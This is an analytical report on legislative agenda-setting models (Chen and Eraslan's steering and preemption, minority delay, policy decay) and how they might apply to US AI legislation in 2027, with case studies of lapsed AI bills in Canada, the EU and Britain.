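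*Delay as Agenda Setting* (Anton and Yao, 2021) models two players who use limited resources to get unrelated proposals accepted, rejected or delayed. A delayed proposal joins the next agenda and changes how the players divide their resources on it, so a player sometimes acts against its own preference on a proposal. In both models, a player can influence what an opponent does later by leaving an issue unsettled.

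### Seizing the moment, preemption and waiting

Example 2 has the same four issues, but D governs in both terms and loses strength in between, from strong to weak. It also makes R more tolerant of policies on D's side. A move to the left of R's ideal bothers R only half as much as an equal move to the right. (The printed preferences for R, ½|x − 1| and |x − 1|, lack their minus signs. Read literally, they would have R prefer policies far from its own ideal, but the article's calculations are correct with the signs in place.)

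While D is strong, it can move either Democratic issue to −1. If it begins with D1, it gains 2.9 in each of the two terms. In the second term it has to bargain over D2 and can move it from 1.75 to −0.5, a gain of 2.25, for a total of 2 × 2.9 + 2.25 = 8.05. If it begins with D2, it gains 2.75 in each term and in the second can bargain D1 from 1.9 to −0.8, a gain of 2.7, for a higher total of 2 × 2.75 + 2.7 = 8.2.

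Chen and Eraslan call this seizing the moment. D uses its strength on the issue where a later compromise would be poor, and leaves for later the issue on which R will concede more. This choice depends on R's tolerance. With the preferences from Example 1, D would get 7.3 from either order and have no reason to put off D1.

In Example 3, both governments are weak again and R takes over in the second term. The status quos are −1.975 on R1, −1.2 on R2, 1.4 on D2 and 1.5 on D1. The status quo on R1 is very bad for R, but it is also quite far from the policy D wants. In the first term D could gain 1.0 by moving D1 from 1.5 to 0.5, or 0.975 by moving R1 to −1.

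If D takes D1 first, it gets 2 × 1.0 = 2. R then moves R1 from −1.975 to −0.025, which leaves D's total at 2. If D takes R1 first, it gets 2 × 0.975 = 1.95. R's best remaining choice is to move D1 from 1.5 to 1, which gives D another 0.5, for a total of 2.45. Taking R1 first is preemptive agenda-setting, in which D settles R's most pressing issue on its own terms before R can. It works only if R then prefers D1 to its own second issue, R2. An opponent with a long list of equally urgent issues would take up the next one instead.

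D can be much less certain about the future when it preempts than when it steers. In Example 3, D gains 0.45 from preemption if R takes over. If D stays in office with weak power, it loses only 0.025 by taking R1 first, because it would have settled R1 in the second term anyway. Preemption is therefore worthwhile if R has about a one in nineteen chance of taking over. Preemption also works under stronger disagreement between the parties than steering does. Chen and Eraslan call preferences strongly partisan when a weak party would still choose its own most pressing issue over the other party's. Under that condition, steering fails because a weak R takes R1 whether or not D has left D1 open. Example 3 meets the condition, and D still preempts.

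Example 4 uses the issues from Example 3, but D stays in power and expects to go from weak to strong. If it settles D1 while weak, it gets 2 × 1.0, and in the second term it can move D2 from 1.4 to −1, for a total of 4.4. If it settles R1 first, it gets 2 × 0.975 and later moves D1 from 1.5 to −1, for a total of 4.45. D therefore settles R1 first. Even a weak D can reach its ideal policy on a Republican issue, because R welcomes the change, so D loses little by leaving its own main issue until it no longer has to compromise.

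The gain from departing from the obvious order is only 0.05 in Example 4, and 0.15 on a total of about 8 in Example 2. Even a mild reaction from voters who want the most pressing problem fixed first could cancel gains this small. Chen and Eraslan constructed the examples to prove that a rational party can depart from the obvious order. Most of their general results about manipulation also show what a party may do under certain conditions, but don't estimate how often real issues would meet those conditions.

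### When the obvious order is best

Chen and Eraslan also work out which departures are possible for each change in power. In their table below, D always governs in the first term, and "none" means that D chooses the issue that would benefit it most in that term.

| D in the first term | D strong in the second term | R strong in the second term | D weak in the second term | R weak in the second term |
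|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | None | None | D2 first (seizing the moment) | D2 first (steering) |
| Weak | R1 first (waiting for the moment) | R1 first (preemption) | None | D2 first (steering) or R1 first (preemption) |

If D has the same strength in both terms, it can get the same deal on an issue now as later. It therefore gains nothing by waiting, and it should settle the issue with the best deal first because that deal will be in force for longer. This is why a weak D that expected to stay in office preferred 5.1 to 4.8 in Example 1.

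Manipulation also does not occur when every government is strong, which Chen and Eraslan describe as a system without checks and balances. A strong R has no need to bargain, so it would take R1, its most pressing issue, in the second term whether or not D had settled D1. D therefore cannot steer it. D also gains nothing from preemption. If D takes R1, a strong R may turn to D1, and the same two issues get settled as before, but with R1 at D's ideal and D1 at R's. D is then no better off in the second term, and it has given up the larger gain from D1 in the first. If R turns to R2 instead, D does even worse.

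The same patterns hold when future power is uncertain, as long as one outcome is likely enough. A party does not put D2 ahead of D1 if it thinks the next government will very probably be strong. It may do so if it thinks the next government will probably be weak, whichever party is in power.

In the model, neither party takes up a controversial issue when each side has at least two issues of its own. A weak party can't, because any change would leave its opponent worse off. A strong D could, but it does better by choosing D2. The status quo on D2 is further from D's ideal than any point between the two parties, so moving it to −1 brings a larger gain. D1 and R1 would both still be open, so the next government would make the same choice whether D had settled D2 or a controversial issue. The same reasoning rules out a third or fourth issue on either side. D also never starts with R2, because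 it would do better with R1 whatever happened next.

With a shorter list, a controversial issue can come first. Suppose there are only two issues, a Republican one at −2 and a controversial one at −0.2, and D is strong now but will be weak in the next term. D does better over the two terms by settling the controversial issue first. This brings it 0.8 per term, or 1.6 in total, and in the second term it can still move the Republican issue to its own ideal with R's consent, which adds 1.0 for a total of 2.6. Settling the Republican issue first would bring D more in the first term, 1.0, but it could then do nothing in the second term, and its total would be 2. Chen and Eraslan describe this case in a footnote, without numbers, but it may be closer to how parties think about a short period of full control than the four main examples are.

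### Which manipulations are wasteful

Economists call an order of laws inefficient if a different choice of issues and policies would make one party better off without hurting the other. Chen and Eraslan apply this test while keeping the limit of one issue per term. They prove that if both parties find one issue more pressing than another, an efficient plan settles the less pressing issue only if it settles the more pressing one in the first term.

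Steering and seizing the moment both fail this test, because D settles D2 first and leaves D1 for later. In Example 1, D ends up with 3.9 and R with 0.9. If the parties had reached the same final policies but swapped issues, with D moving D1 to 0.25 in the first term and R moving D2 to 1 in the second, D would have ended up with 4.05 and R with 1.05.

The parties cannot make this deal because neither can enforce it and R would not keep its side. Once D1 is out of the way, R gains 0.8 from R1 and only 0.75 from D2, so it would turn to R1. That extra 0.05 for R prevents an agreement worth 0.15 to each party. Steering leaves both parties worse off than the deal would, but better off than the obvious order, under which D would have got 3.6 and R 0.8.

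Preemption can be efficient. R1 is R's most pressing issue, so settling it first doesn't delay any issue that both parties consider more urgent. In Example 3, preemption also helps R because R's worst problem is partly solved a term earlier. R ends up with 2.45, compared with 1.95 if D had taken its own issue first. In Example 4, D again settles R1 and then D1, and that outcome is also efficient because no other choice of issues would give the two parties a larger combined gain.

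Chen and Eraslan conclude that checks and balances have a drawback, since manipulation occurs only where they exist and some of it is inefficient. That is true within the model, but the parties would not necessarily do better without them. With the issues from Example 1, two strong governments would choose the obvious order, with D moving D1 to −1 and R then moving R1 to 1. D would get 4.2 and R only 0.2, because each pushes a policy far past what the other wanted. Both would prefer moving D1 to 0.1 in the first term and D2 to 1 in the second, which would give D 4.35 and R 0.75.

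### Health reform in 2010 and the crime bill of 1994

Chen and Eraslan use the model to interpret two episodes from US politics. The first is Barack Obama's decision to pursue health reform during an economic crisis, which puzzled many observers. They treat the economy as the more pressing issue for the Democrats and health care as the less pressing one. The Democrats controlled both chambers of Congress and could expect to be weaker later, so they took up health care while they were strong. They could also leave economic problems unresolved because the Republicans would want to deal with them too, which would be a case of steering. Chen and Eraslan cite news reports from June 2009 in which Obama urged his party to use the opportunity.

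The timing fits well, since the Democrats had 60 Senate seats for only a few months in 2009 and early 2010 and lost the House in the next election. But Congress had already passed a very large stimulus in February 2009, more than a year before the health law, so it had at least partly dealt with the most pressing issue first. Chen and Eraslan also note that if the status quo on one issue is bad enough for both parties, which they call a crisis, the government takes that issue first and there is no manipulation. The economy of early 2009 looks very much like a crisis in this sense.

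Health care was also probably not a Democratic issue in the model's sense, meaning one where both parties want to move policy in the same direction and disagree only about how far. No Republican voted for the final law, although the vote alone does not settle the question, because a strong D can push a Democratic issue past the point that R would accept. A simpler explanation, based on the footnote on controversial issues, is that the Democrats used a short period of full control to do something they could never have done by agreement.

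The second episode is Bill Clinton's 1994 crime bill. Crime had long been a Republican issue, but the Democrats passed a law on it that included policies of their own, such as prevention programmes and a ban on assault weapons. Chen and Eraslan connect this with "triangulation", a strategy that Clinton's adviser Dick Morris described as using "your party's solutions to solve the other side's problems". In their reading, the law kept the Republicans from passing something more drastic after they won both chambers that November.

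The Democrats held the presidency and both chambers when they passed it, but they had fewer than 60 Senate seats, so they can reasonably count as a weak government, the only kind that preempts in the table. It is less clear whether they expected to lose power, since they had controlled the House for forty years. However, the calculation for Example 3 shows that a small risk of defeat can be enough for a party to preempt when it gives up little by acting first.

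Later events fit the model less well. In the model, after successful preemption, the new government turns to the other party's most pressing issue. Instead, the Republican House passed bills within months to rewrite parts of the 1994 crime law, which the basic model rules out by assuming that nobody reopens a settled issue. Chen and Eraslan also mention a simpler explanation for the 1994 law. A party that voters distrust on crime may pass a crime law to take away a reason to vote for its opponents. This motive would lead to the same law, but it is absent from the model, where elections do not depend on what the government does.

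Both stories show that the model's reasoning is plausible, but neither tests it well. Chen and Eraslan decided which issue was more pressing after they knew which one had come first, and the table allows so many different orders that some entry will fit most cases. Romer and Rosenthal had a better test, because Oregon law fixed each district's fallback in 1916 and anyone could look it up before the vote. A comparable test of the order of laws would have to measure how bad each party considered each status quo at the start of each of many terms, before anyone knew what the government would do.

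## How do real legislatures differ from the one-issue-per-term model?

In Chen and Eraslan's model, the governing party can pick any issue it likes, settles one per term, and has the same chance of re-election whatever it does. An issue it leaves alone is no worse in the next term. None of these assumptions holds in Congress. Some of the differences only reduce what a party gains by ordering issues strategically, but others reverse the model's prediction.

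### How much of the agenda is optional

Jack Walker (1977), in *Setting the Agenda in the U.S. Senate*, ranked the Senate's business by how much choice senators had about taking it up. They had the least choice over problems that recur on a schedule, such as the yearly budget. Other problems recur irregularly, for instance when an existing programme runs into trouble, and senators also have to respond to crises. Only what Walker called chosen problems fit the model's assumption that legislators choose freely. He argued that when senators chose a problem, they preferred one that affected many people, with convincing evidence that it was serious and a solution that was easy to understand.

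Walker studied safety laws that Congress passed on cars in 1966, coal mines in 1969 and workplaces in general in 1970. He thought the success of the car law encouraged people to look for other dangers that Congress could address similarly. In Chen and Eraslan's model, settling one issue has no effect on how hard the next one is. If Walker was right, a party might do well to begin with an AI law that is easy to pass, such as incident reporting, because a later law on audits could rely on the same definitions and agency and win many of the same votes. Three laws are weak evidence, though, and an explosion that killed 78 miners in West Virginia in 1968 had given Congress a separate reason to act on coal mines.

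In *Congress and the Politics of Problem Solving* (2012), E. Scott Adler and John Wilkerson emphasise laws that expire. Congress often authorises a programme for only a few years, so the committee in charge knows long in advance when it will have to write a new bill. Members of both parties usually want the programme to continue, which makes the renewal hard to put off. The annual spending and defence acts, which make up most of the 119th Congress's longest laws, fit this pattern.

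Because legislatures have so much unavoidable business, the limit of one issue per term may be more realistic for AI than for legislation as a whole. The expiry dates of existing laws can also affect which AI issue comes up. The 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks lapsed in the autumn of 2025, and Congress revived it in the act that ended that year's government shutdown. Congress could attach a bill on reporting AI cyber incidents to a similar renewal. Supporters of independent AI audits have no such opportunity, because there is no federal AI audit law to renew.

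Committees will also spend part of 2027 on investigations. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists inquiries that members have promised or asked for, including ones into Nvidia, Google and companies that supply surveillance tools to the Department of Homeland Security. In FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*, Zoe Lofgren, who is poised to lead the House science committee, names AI, quantum technology and fusion as her three priorities for legislation. Her committee also plans to examine the administration's changes to research funding, and hearings on those changes will need the same staff and many of the same days as an AI bill.

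### What a divided majority leaves alone

Each party in the model has a single view on every issue. Cox and McCubbins, in *Setting the Agenda*, compare a party in the House to a law firm, with senior and junior partners. The Speaker and the committee chairs can each stop a bill, for example by refusing to hold a hearing or delaying a vote. Other members could in theory overrule them, but doing so usually takes too much effort.

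Leaders who can block bills can influence policy even if they cannot tell anyone how to vote. Suppose some existing policies are to the left of what the median House member wants and others are to the right. If a Democratic majority keeps the first group off the floor, the House will vote only on changes that move policy to the left, even if each bill ends up exactly where the median member wants it.

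Cox and McCubbins use this example to answer the political scientist Keith Krehbiel, who had argued that the parties' efforts to influence votes are negligible or cancel out, so that policy ends up in the centre of the chamber. They admit the example is exaggerated, because even Democrats will accept a move to the right if the existing policy is extreme enough.

The majority's power to pass bills, unlike its power to block them, depends on how much its members agree. When they disagree, they want to keep their right to stop each other's bills, and the party avoids issues that would split it. This can change the predicted order, because the issue where Democrats most dislike the status quo may also be the one where they disagree most about the remedy.

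AI comes close to that description. In June 2026, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that some Democrats were looking for compromise while others wanted sweeping regulation, and that a leading House Democrat had undercut a bipartisan draft. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that by December lawmakers still had no clear consensus on which core ideas could make it into a final bill, and had not agreed on whether federal rules should displace state ones. If Cox and McCubbins are right, leaders will start with the issues that divide their members least. Federal preemption would be a poor choice by that standard, although Republicans may demand it in return for their votes.

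Lanny Martin found a similar tendency among coalition governments in *The Government Agenda in Parliamentary Democracies* (2004), which used data on the timing and content of more than 800 government bills from four European countries. The governments tended to introduce bills earlier when the coalition partners held similar positions on the subject, and to postpone divisive bills. A bill introduced late in a term may never pass, so postponement can determine which laws a government makes as well as their order.

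A faction of an American party cannot bring down the government, so party leaders have less reason than a European prime minister to accommodate one. House Democrats will also have a comfortable margin. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 of the 435 seats, so about 40 of them could vote against a bill and it would still pass without Republican votes.

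### The dispute over a select committee on AI

A majority party also has to decide which of its members will write the bills. Several House committees share responsibility for AI. The science committee oversees the agency that would write technical standards, Foreign Affairs handles export controls, Judiciary handles many questions of liability, and Energy and Commerce handles consumer protection. A select committee, which is a special panel that a chamber sets up for one subject, could decide which AI issue should go first if it had the power to write legislation. Otherwise, it could hold hearings and make recommendations.

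Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker in January, began with an arrangement that threatened nobody. *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, 2025) describes a group of House Democrats that would work with the existing committees throughout 2026 to develop expertise on AI. Lofgren and Frank Pallone became co-chairs because they were the senior Democrats on the Science Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee, respectively.

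In September 2026, House Democrats were considering creating a select committee if they won the chamber, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Jeffries declined to rule one out in October. By November, some Democrats due to lead committees were campaigning against a panel that could take subjects away from them, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues mention.

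This is how Cox and McCubbins would expect senior partners to behave. A chair who has waited years for a majority would lose control of a subject just as it became important. The chairs also have a practical argument, since their staff already work on AI bills and a new committee would need time to hire people and agree on its rules. House Democrats had a similar quarrel in 2007, when Speaker Nancy Pelosi created a select committee on global warming over the objections of John Dingell, the chair of Energy and Commerce. The new committee had no power to write legislation. The main climate bill of 2009 went through Energy and Commerce, passed the House and died in the Senate.

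Senators are also arguing over whether to create a select committee on AI. Ruben Gallego and Ben Ray Luján each asked for one in September. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) quotes Luján as saying that it would "complement, not displace" the work of existing committees. After the election, John Hickenlooper pressed both candidates for Democratic leader to create one, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee. Ron Wyden and Bernie Sanders, who both expect to chair committees, did not commit. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, said that taking the issue away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Chuck Schumer, who defeated Van Hollen for leader on December 1, has not said where he stands.

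If the committees keep their separate parts of the subject, several AI issues can advance at once and compete only when they reach the floor. The result would depend heavily on which chair moves fastest. A select committee with power over legislation could compare audits with liability before either reached the floor. A panel without that power might improve members' knowledge, but it would leave the choice to the leaders and the chairs. An earlier group of this kind, Schumer's working group, recommended in 2024 that the United States spend at least $32 billion on AI over three years, but Hindustan Times reports that such efforts have not advanced bills beyond basic proposals and road maps.

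### How a minority uses delay

The House minority has little control over the agenda. Stan reported in *Action, not vacation* (September 2026) that 107 House Democrats had asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel the recess and vote on AI safeguards. They could not force a vote without 218 members' signatures.

Senators in the minority have more influence because they can use up floor time. Even when 60 senators want to end debate, opponents can insist on a day's wait before the vote and 30 hours of debate after it, and they can repeat this at several stages of a bill. *Limited Obstruction* (Fong and Krehbiel 2018) models a minority that can delay bills but cannot stop them. It notes that the health law of 2010 and the Dodd-Frank banking law each took about a month of floor time.

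In the simplest version, two periods are left in the session. The majority can pass any bill on its list, but the minority announces beforehand whether each bill will take one period or two. Fong and Krehbiel give an example based on the weeks after the 2010 election, when Republicans had won the House but had not yet taken control of it.

| Bill | Value to Democrats | Value to Republicans |
|---|---|---|
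| Disclosure of election spending | 6 | −5 |
| Repeal of the ban on openly gay people in the military | 5 | −3 |
| New START arms treaty | 3 | −1 |

Without any delay, Democrats would pass the first two bills and gain 11, and Republicans would lose 8. If Republicans delayed every bill, Democrats would spend both periods on the disclosure bill and gain 6, and Republicans would lose 5. Republicans do better by offering not to delay the repeal or the treaty. Democrats then pass those two, because they gain 8 instead of 6, and Republicans lose only 4. The Democratic majority gives up the bill it wants most, although Republicans could not have blocked it.

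In December 2010 the Senate repealed the ban and ratified the treaty with little resistance. Fong and Krehbiel present this as an illustration, not a test. The example is weakest on the disclosure bill, which had earlier fallen one vote short of the 60 it needed. If Democrats could never have passed it, Republicans had no reason to make concessions to keep it off the floor. The basic model also assumes that the minority will carry out its threats.

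Suppose Democrats are a weak governing party that most wants a tough liability law, but could also pass laws on audits and incident reporting. Republicans might let the audit and reporting laws through quickly, despite disliking them, so that no time remains for liability. The majority can therefore pass bills that the minority dislikes as long as the minority fears something worse. This contradicts Chen and Eraslan's prediction that a weak governing party will leave controversial issues alone when each side has enough issues of its own.

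However, the threat has to be believable. Senate Democrats will have 56 seats, so they will need four Republicans to end debate, and President Trump can veto whatever they pass. Threatening to pass a liability law without Republican support would therefore not be believable in 2027.

Fong and Krehbiel's result about bills that both sides want may therefore be more useful. If both sides want a second bill in addition to the majority's favourite, the majority passes both. The minority cannot stop the favourite, so it is better off saving time for the second bill. A law on testing models for nuclear and biological dangers could be that second bill. Amy Klobuchar has been working on one, and Cruz told WFTV that he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk.

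### Several issues in one law

Legislatures can also settle more than one issue with a single vote. In Chen and Eraslan's first example, D's ideal policy is −1 and R's is 1. If a weak D moves issue R1 from −1.4 to −1, D and R each gain 0.4. On a controversial issue with a status quo of 0, D can do nothing alone, because any move to the left hurts R. But if D could put both changes in one bill, it could move the second issue to −0.4. R's loss on that issue would cancel its gain on R1, leaving it no worse off, and D would gain 0.8 instead of 0.4.

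A rider is a provision that members attach to a bill on another subject, usually one that has to pass. It needs almost no floor time of its own, and the president can veto it only by vetoing the whole bill. Supporters of stricter AI chip export rules tried this with the defence bill in late 2026. But a few negotiators decide near the end which riders stay in, and they can drop one without a public vote. Riders also work better for issues related to the main bill, so chip export rules fit into a defence bill more easily than a general right to sue AI developers does.

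An omnibus law combines many measures in one text, and can unite groups that would each be too small to pass a bill alone. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested to AP that Democrats might align their proposals with the White House's legislative framework of March 2026. In that framework, the White House asked Congress to protect children and prevent a surge in electricity costs, among other things. If Democrats combined those measures with safety rules for frontier developers, a veto by Trump would also block measures the White House had requested. But every added measure takes time to draft, may involve another committee and gives somebody a new reason to vote no. A dispute over federal preemption could hold up parts of the bill that would have passed alone.

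Members can also trade votes on separate bills, so they don't have to agree on one text. If one vote comes months before the other, the trade depends on trust, because the side that gets its bill first may not keep its promise. William Riker and Steven Brams (1973) pointed out in *The Paradox of Vote Trading* that a series of trades can leave every member worse off, because each trade benefits the members who make it but hurts others.

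Delegation to an agency probably saves Congress the most time in the long run, because Congress would not have to decide which tests a model must pass or revisit the question whenever the technology changed. But Congress gives up control when it delegates. *Delegating Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran 1999) found that Congress gives the executive branch less discretion when the other party holds the presidency, as it will from January 2027. Lofgren already wants laws that are "more prescriptive on how money is spent", she told FedScoop, because agencies have withheld money that Congress instructed them to spend.

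Democrats who distrust the administration may prefer a liability law, which courts would enforce, to evaluation standards that an agency under Trump would write. They could also write the standards into the law, but that would take more time and technical staff. The parties in Chen and Eraslan's model don't face this choice, because every law takes effect exactly as intended.

### Problems that get worse while they wait

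Steven Callander and Gregory Martin's *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay* (2017) drops the assumption that a policy stays equally good until somebody changes it. In its model, a policy has a position on the left–right scale, on which legislators disagree, and a quality, which they all want to be high. Quality falls as the world changes, so legislators who were once content to leave a compromise alone come to want a replacement. Whoever controls the agenda can then use the update to move the policy toward her own position. Romer and Rosenthal's budget official had the same kind of advantage when the fallback was bad.

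Some AI rules will become outdated faster than others. A law that prescribes particular tests could be out of date within months if new models learn to recognise the tests or become dangerous in ways the tests do not cover. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. A right to sue for damage would probably stay useful for longer, because courts can apply it to accidents that lawmakers did not foresee.

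Decay is a serious threat to steering, in which a party leaves its own worst problem for its successor. In Chen and Eraslan's first example, D leaves D1 open because R will gain 0.9 from it and only 0.8 from R1. If the status quo on R1 drifts from −1.4 to just past −1.45 before R takes over, R gains more from R1 than from D1 and the plan fails. That drift is 2.5 per cent of the distance between the two parties' ideal policies. Nobody can forecast the harm from AI two years ahead that accurately.

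A party may still be tempted to wait until a problem is so bad that its opponents will accept almost any remedy. Waiting would get the party a better bargain, but the damage in the meantime could be irreversible. Once the problem is a crisis for both parties, the government in the model deals with it first.

### Voters who dislike waiting

Hickenlooper wrote to the Democratic leaders that the party had a "two-year audition" before the next presidential election, and he named AI safety as one of three priorities. He evidently believes that what Congress does about AI can affect who governs afterwards, a possibility that Chen and Eraslan exclude from their model.

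A fairly small effect on voters would be enough to make steering a mistake. Suppose D, in the first example, has a 70 per cent chance of losing power and will be weak if it stays. Steering is then worth 4.17 to D on average, and the obvious order 4.05. If settling its most pressing issue first reduced D's chance of defeat to below 62 per cent, the obvious order would be better.

Preemptive agenda-setting, in which D settles R's most pressing issue before R can, is much safer. In the third example, where D again has a 70 per cent chance of defeat, D should abandon this plan only if the obvious order would cut that chance to below about 38 per cent. These figures cover only policy gains, so a party that also values power for its own sake would abandon either plan sooner.

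It is less certain that voters punish delay on AI. In the September AP-NORC poll that AP cites, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. These people might reward any law that appeared to slow it down, or might not notice such a law.

Voters may also blame the president when a bill fails. Tim Groseclose and Nolan McCarty (2001), in *The Politics of Blame*, modelled a Congress that tries to make the president look extreme by sending him bills he will veto. A party with this motive would take up controversial issues that it had no hope of settling. Lori Trahan may advance a stricter version of the FRONTIER Act without her Republican co-author, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. She could be preparing for a veto, but she could just as well be making an opening bid in a negotiation.

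### When bills compete for the same place

In Chen and Eraslan's model, one party both writes the bill and puts it on the agenda. In Čopič and Katz's model, committees write the bills and the Speaker chooses which ones reach the agenda. When committees compete for a single place on the agenda, they trim their bills to suit the Speaker, sometimes so much that policy would not change at all. In one version of their example, when there is room for both committees' bills, policy in two fields can change by a full unit each, even though the Speaker dislikes the changes.

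Extra places on the agenda can hurt the Speaker by weakening the competition for them, but a Speaker who agrees with the committees can use them to get more done. Places will be scarce in 2027, so even if committee chairs defeat the plan for a select committee, they could still have to adapt their AI bills to what Jeffries or Schumer wants.

Palmer's *Taking Plenary Time Seriously* asks why members would give one person so much control. In his model, the legislature takes up issues at random unless a majority accepts a calendar proposed by one member, who then becomes Speaker. Every issue that reaches the floor ends at the median member's preferred policy, so the Speaker influences which policies change but not what they change to.

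In Palmer's simulations of a nine-member legislature, most members did better with a chosen calendar than with a random one, and the benefit was greatest when time was shortest. The Speaker gained most when there was room for about half the issues, such as five out of nine. She then had enough places for the changes she wanted, and the shortage gave her a reason to leave out the rest. These are early results from a conference poster, and the simulated members have random preferences and no parties. Still, the results suggest that a leader with only one place to fill is in a weaker position than a leader with several. Neither model has a second term, so neither provides evidence about steering or preemption.

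### Which predictions survive

Romer and Rosenthal's point that a bad status quo helps whoever makes the proposal applies well to real legislatures. A president who would veto a separate AI bill may sign a defence bill that contains it, because the status quo without a defence bill is worse for him than accepting the AI provisions.

In practice, a weak party can combine controversial issues with something its opponents want or take them up to provoke a veto, so Chen and Eraslan's conclusion that it leaves them alone does not hold. Steering is also unlikely to explain much, because it requires a united party, an accurate forecast of its opponents' priorities and voters who do not mind the delay. Seizing the moment requires strong power, which neither party will have in Washington in 2027.

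Preemptive agenda-setting is the most plausible of the four strategies, because it is worthwhile even if the risk of losing power is small. Trahan's revised bill, which would displace only state AI laws less strict than the federal standard, could become an example. A future Republican government might prefer to displace all state AI laws, so Democrats have a reason to settle the question first.

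The comparison with the model is not exact. Many Democrats may prefer the current mix of state laws to any federal preemption. If so, preemption is controversial, and in the model a weak party has no way to settle a controversial issue alone. A bill that also contains safety rules could avoid this problem, but Trump would have to sign it, and Democrats would benefit in the long run only if the next government did not reopen the question.

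## What happens to AI rules when a term ends or power changes hands?

In Chen and Eraslan's basic model, an unsettled issue rolls over to the next term unchanged, and a settled issue stays settled. In real legislatures, an unsettled issue also carries over, but the bill to settle it may expire when the term ends. Companies that had no federal duty to report AI incidents in December will still have none in January. If the bill to create that duty has expired, its sponsors can reintroduce the same text, as the sponsors of this Congress's unfinished AI bills can from January 3, 2027, but they have to repeat the hearings, the committee votes and much of the bargaining.

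### Which bills survive an election

| | End of a session | Election |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Bills carry over from the first year of a Congress to the second | All bills lapse when the old Congress ends |
| United Kingdom | Bills fall unless Parliament agrees to carry them over | All bills fall when Parliament dissolves |
| Canada | Bills die at prorogation, but the House of Commons can agree to revive them in the next session | All bills die when Parliament dissolves |
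| European Union | No effect | The European Commission's proposals stay open until the Commission withdraws them |

In Canada, prorogation ends a session of Parliament without an election and dissolves legislative committees. Blakes' *Digital policy issues face uncertain future after prorogation of Parliament* (2025) notes that a reintroduced bill must pass three readings in each chamber again. In the EU, a newly elected Parliament can resume its predecessor's work on an existing proposal.

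In the three national systems, opponents can defeat a bill by delaying it until time runs out. An EU proposal has no such deadline, which helps its supporters as long as the Commission is one of them.

### Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022. It would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems. A minister could have ordered an audit, or ordered a company to stop using a system that threatened serious and imminent harm. Gowling WLG's *Federal privacy reform* explains that the government put AIDA into Bill C-27 with a new privacy act and a tribunal for privacy cases. The combination surprised many people. According to Mondaq's *The Demise of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)*, many also objected that the government had not significantly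 consulted industry or civil society groups beforehand.

Bill C-27 contained both AIDA and a privacy reform. A Commons committee was still going through it clause by clause on January 6, 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and Parliament's session ended at his request. The bill lapsed when the session ended, and an election in April left the Commons no chance to revive it. Trudeau's Liberal Party won that election under Mark Carney, but Carney's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in June that the government would put less emphasis on regulation.

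AIDA's text, the proposed amendments and the committee's evidence remain on the public record, and a later government can use them. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What's Next After AIDA?* also points to AI rules that did not depend on the bill, including Ontario's Bill 194 and federal Treasury Board instruments. But these mainly govern how public bodies use AI, so they do little to replace the bill's duties on private developers. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which the government launched in November 2024, also outlasted the bill. A successor to AIDA would need a new consultation and committee review, and a broader coalition than AIDA had.

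A cybersecurity bill that died on the same day was revived much faster. Both chambers had already passed versions of that bill, C-26, and in June 2025 the government reintroduced most of its text as Bill C-8. Bills with less agreement behind them have had a harder time. According to Fasken's *Prorogation's digital impact* (2025), the online harms bill of 2024 was the government's second attempt, after one that died in 2021. The 2024 bill died in the same prorogation as AIDA.

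### The EU's AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people who sue under national fault-based liability laws over harm from an AI system. The directive would have let courts order the provider of a high-risk system to disclose evidence. If the victim proved certain kinds of fault, a court could also have presumed that the fault caused the system's harmful output, and the defendant would have had to disprove the link.

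The proposal survived the European election of June 2024, and the Parliament's legal affairs committee resumed work on it. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The Parliament's lead negotiator, Axel Voss, objected. Neither the Parliament nor the member governments can formally propose an EU law of this kind, so supporters now have to persuade the Commission to propose a new one.

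Much of the failed proposal's substance was also in a revision of the EU's product liability rules, which the Commission had proposed on the same day in 2022. The revision became law in 2024 and covers products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and has its own rules on disclosing evidence and presuming causation. People injured by a defective AI system can use it, but those who lose a job offer because of a biased system generally cannot, and still depend on national law and EU rules against discrimination. The revision probably also weakened the case for the failed proposal, because it dealt with the injuries that are easiest to explain to voters.

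### Britain's promised frontier AI bill

The new Labour government announced in July 2024 that it would seek to put legal requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. MLex's *UK businesses could see an AI bill by April 2026* reported the Ada Lovelace Institute's estimate that a draft could appear by April or May 2026 if a consultation began in late October. In November 2025, a member of the House of Lords was still asking when the consultation and the bill would appear (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In January 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave no date in a written answer, saying that the government "does not speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary sessions" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

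Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, and the government's AI update of September 7 listed no frontier AI bill. At the Labour conference soon afterwards, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Narayan argued copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. The lawyer John Buyers replied that this was an overstatement, because a developer who trains on unlicensed material mainly risks a civil lawsuit from the owners.

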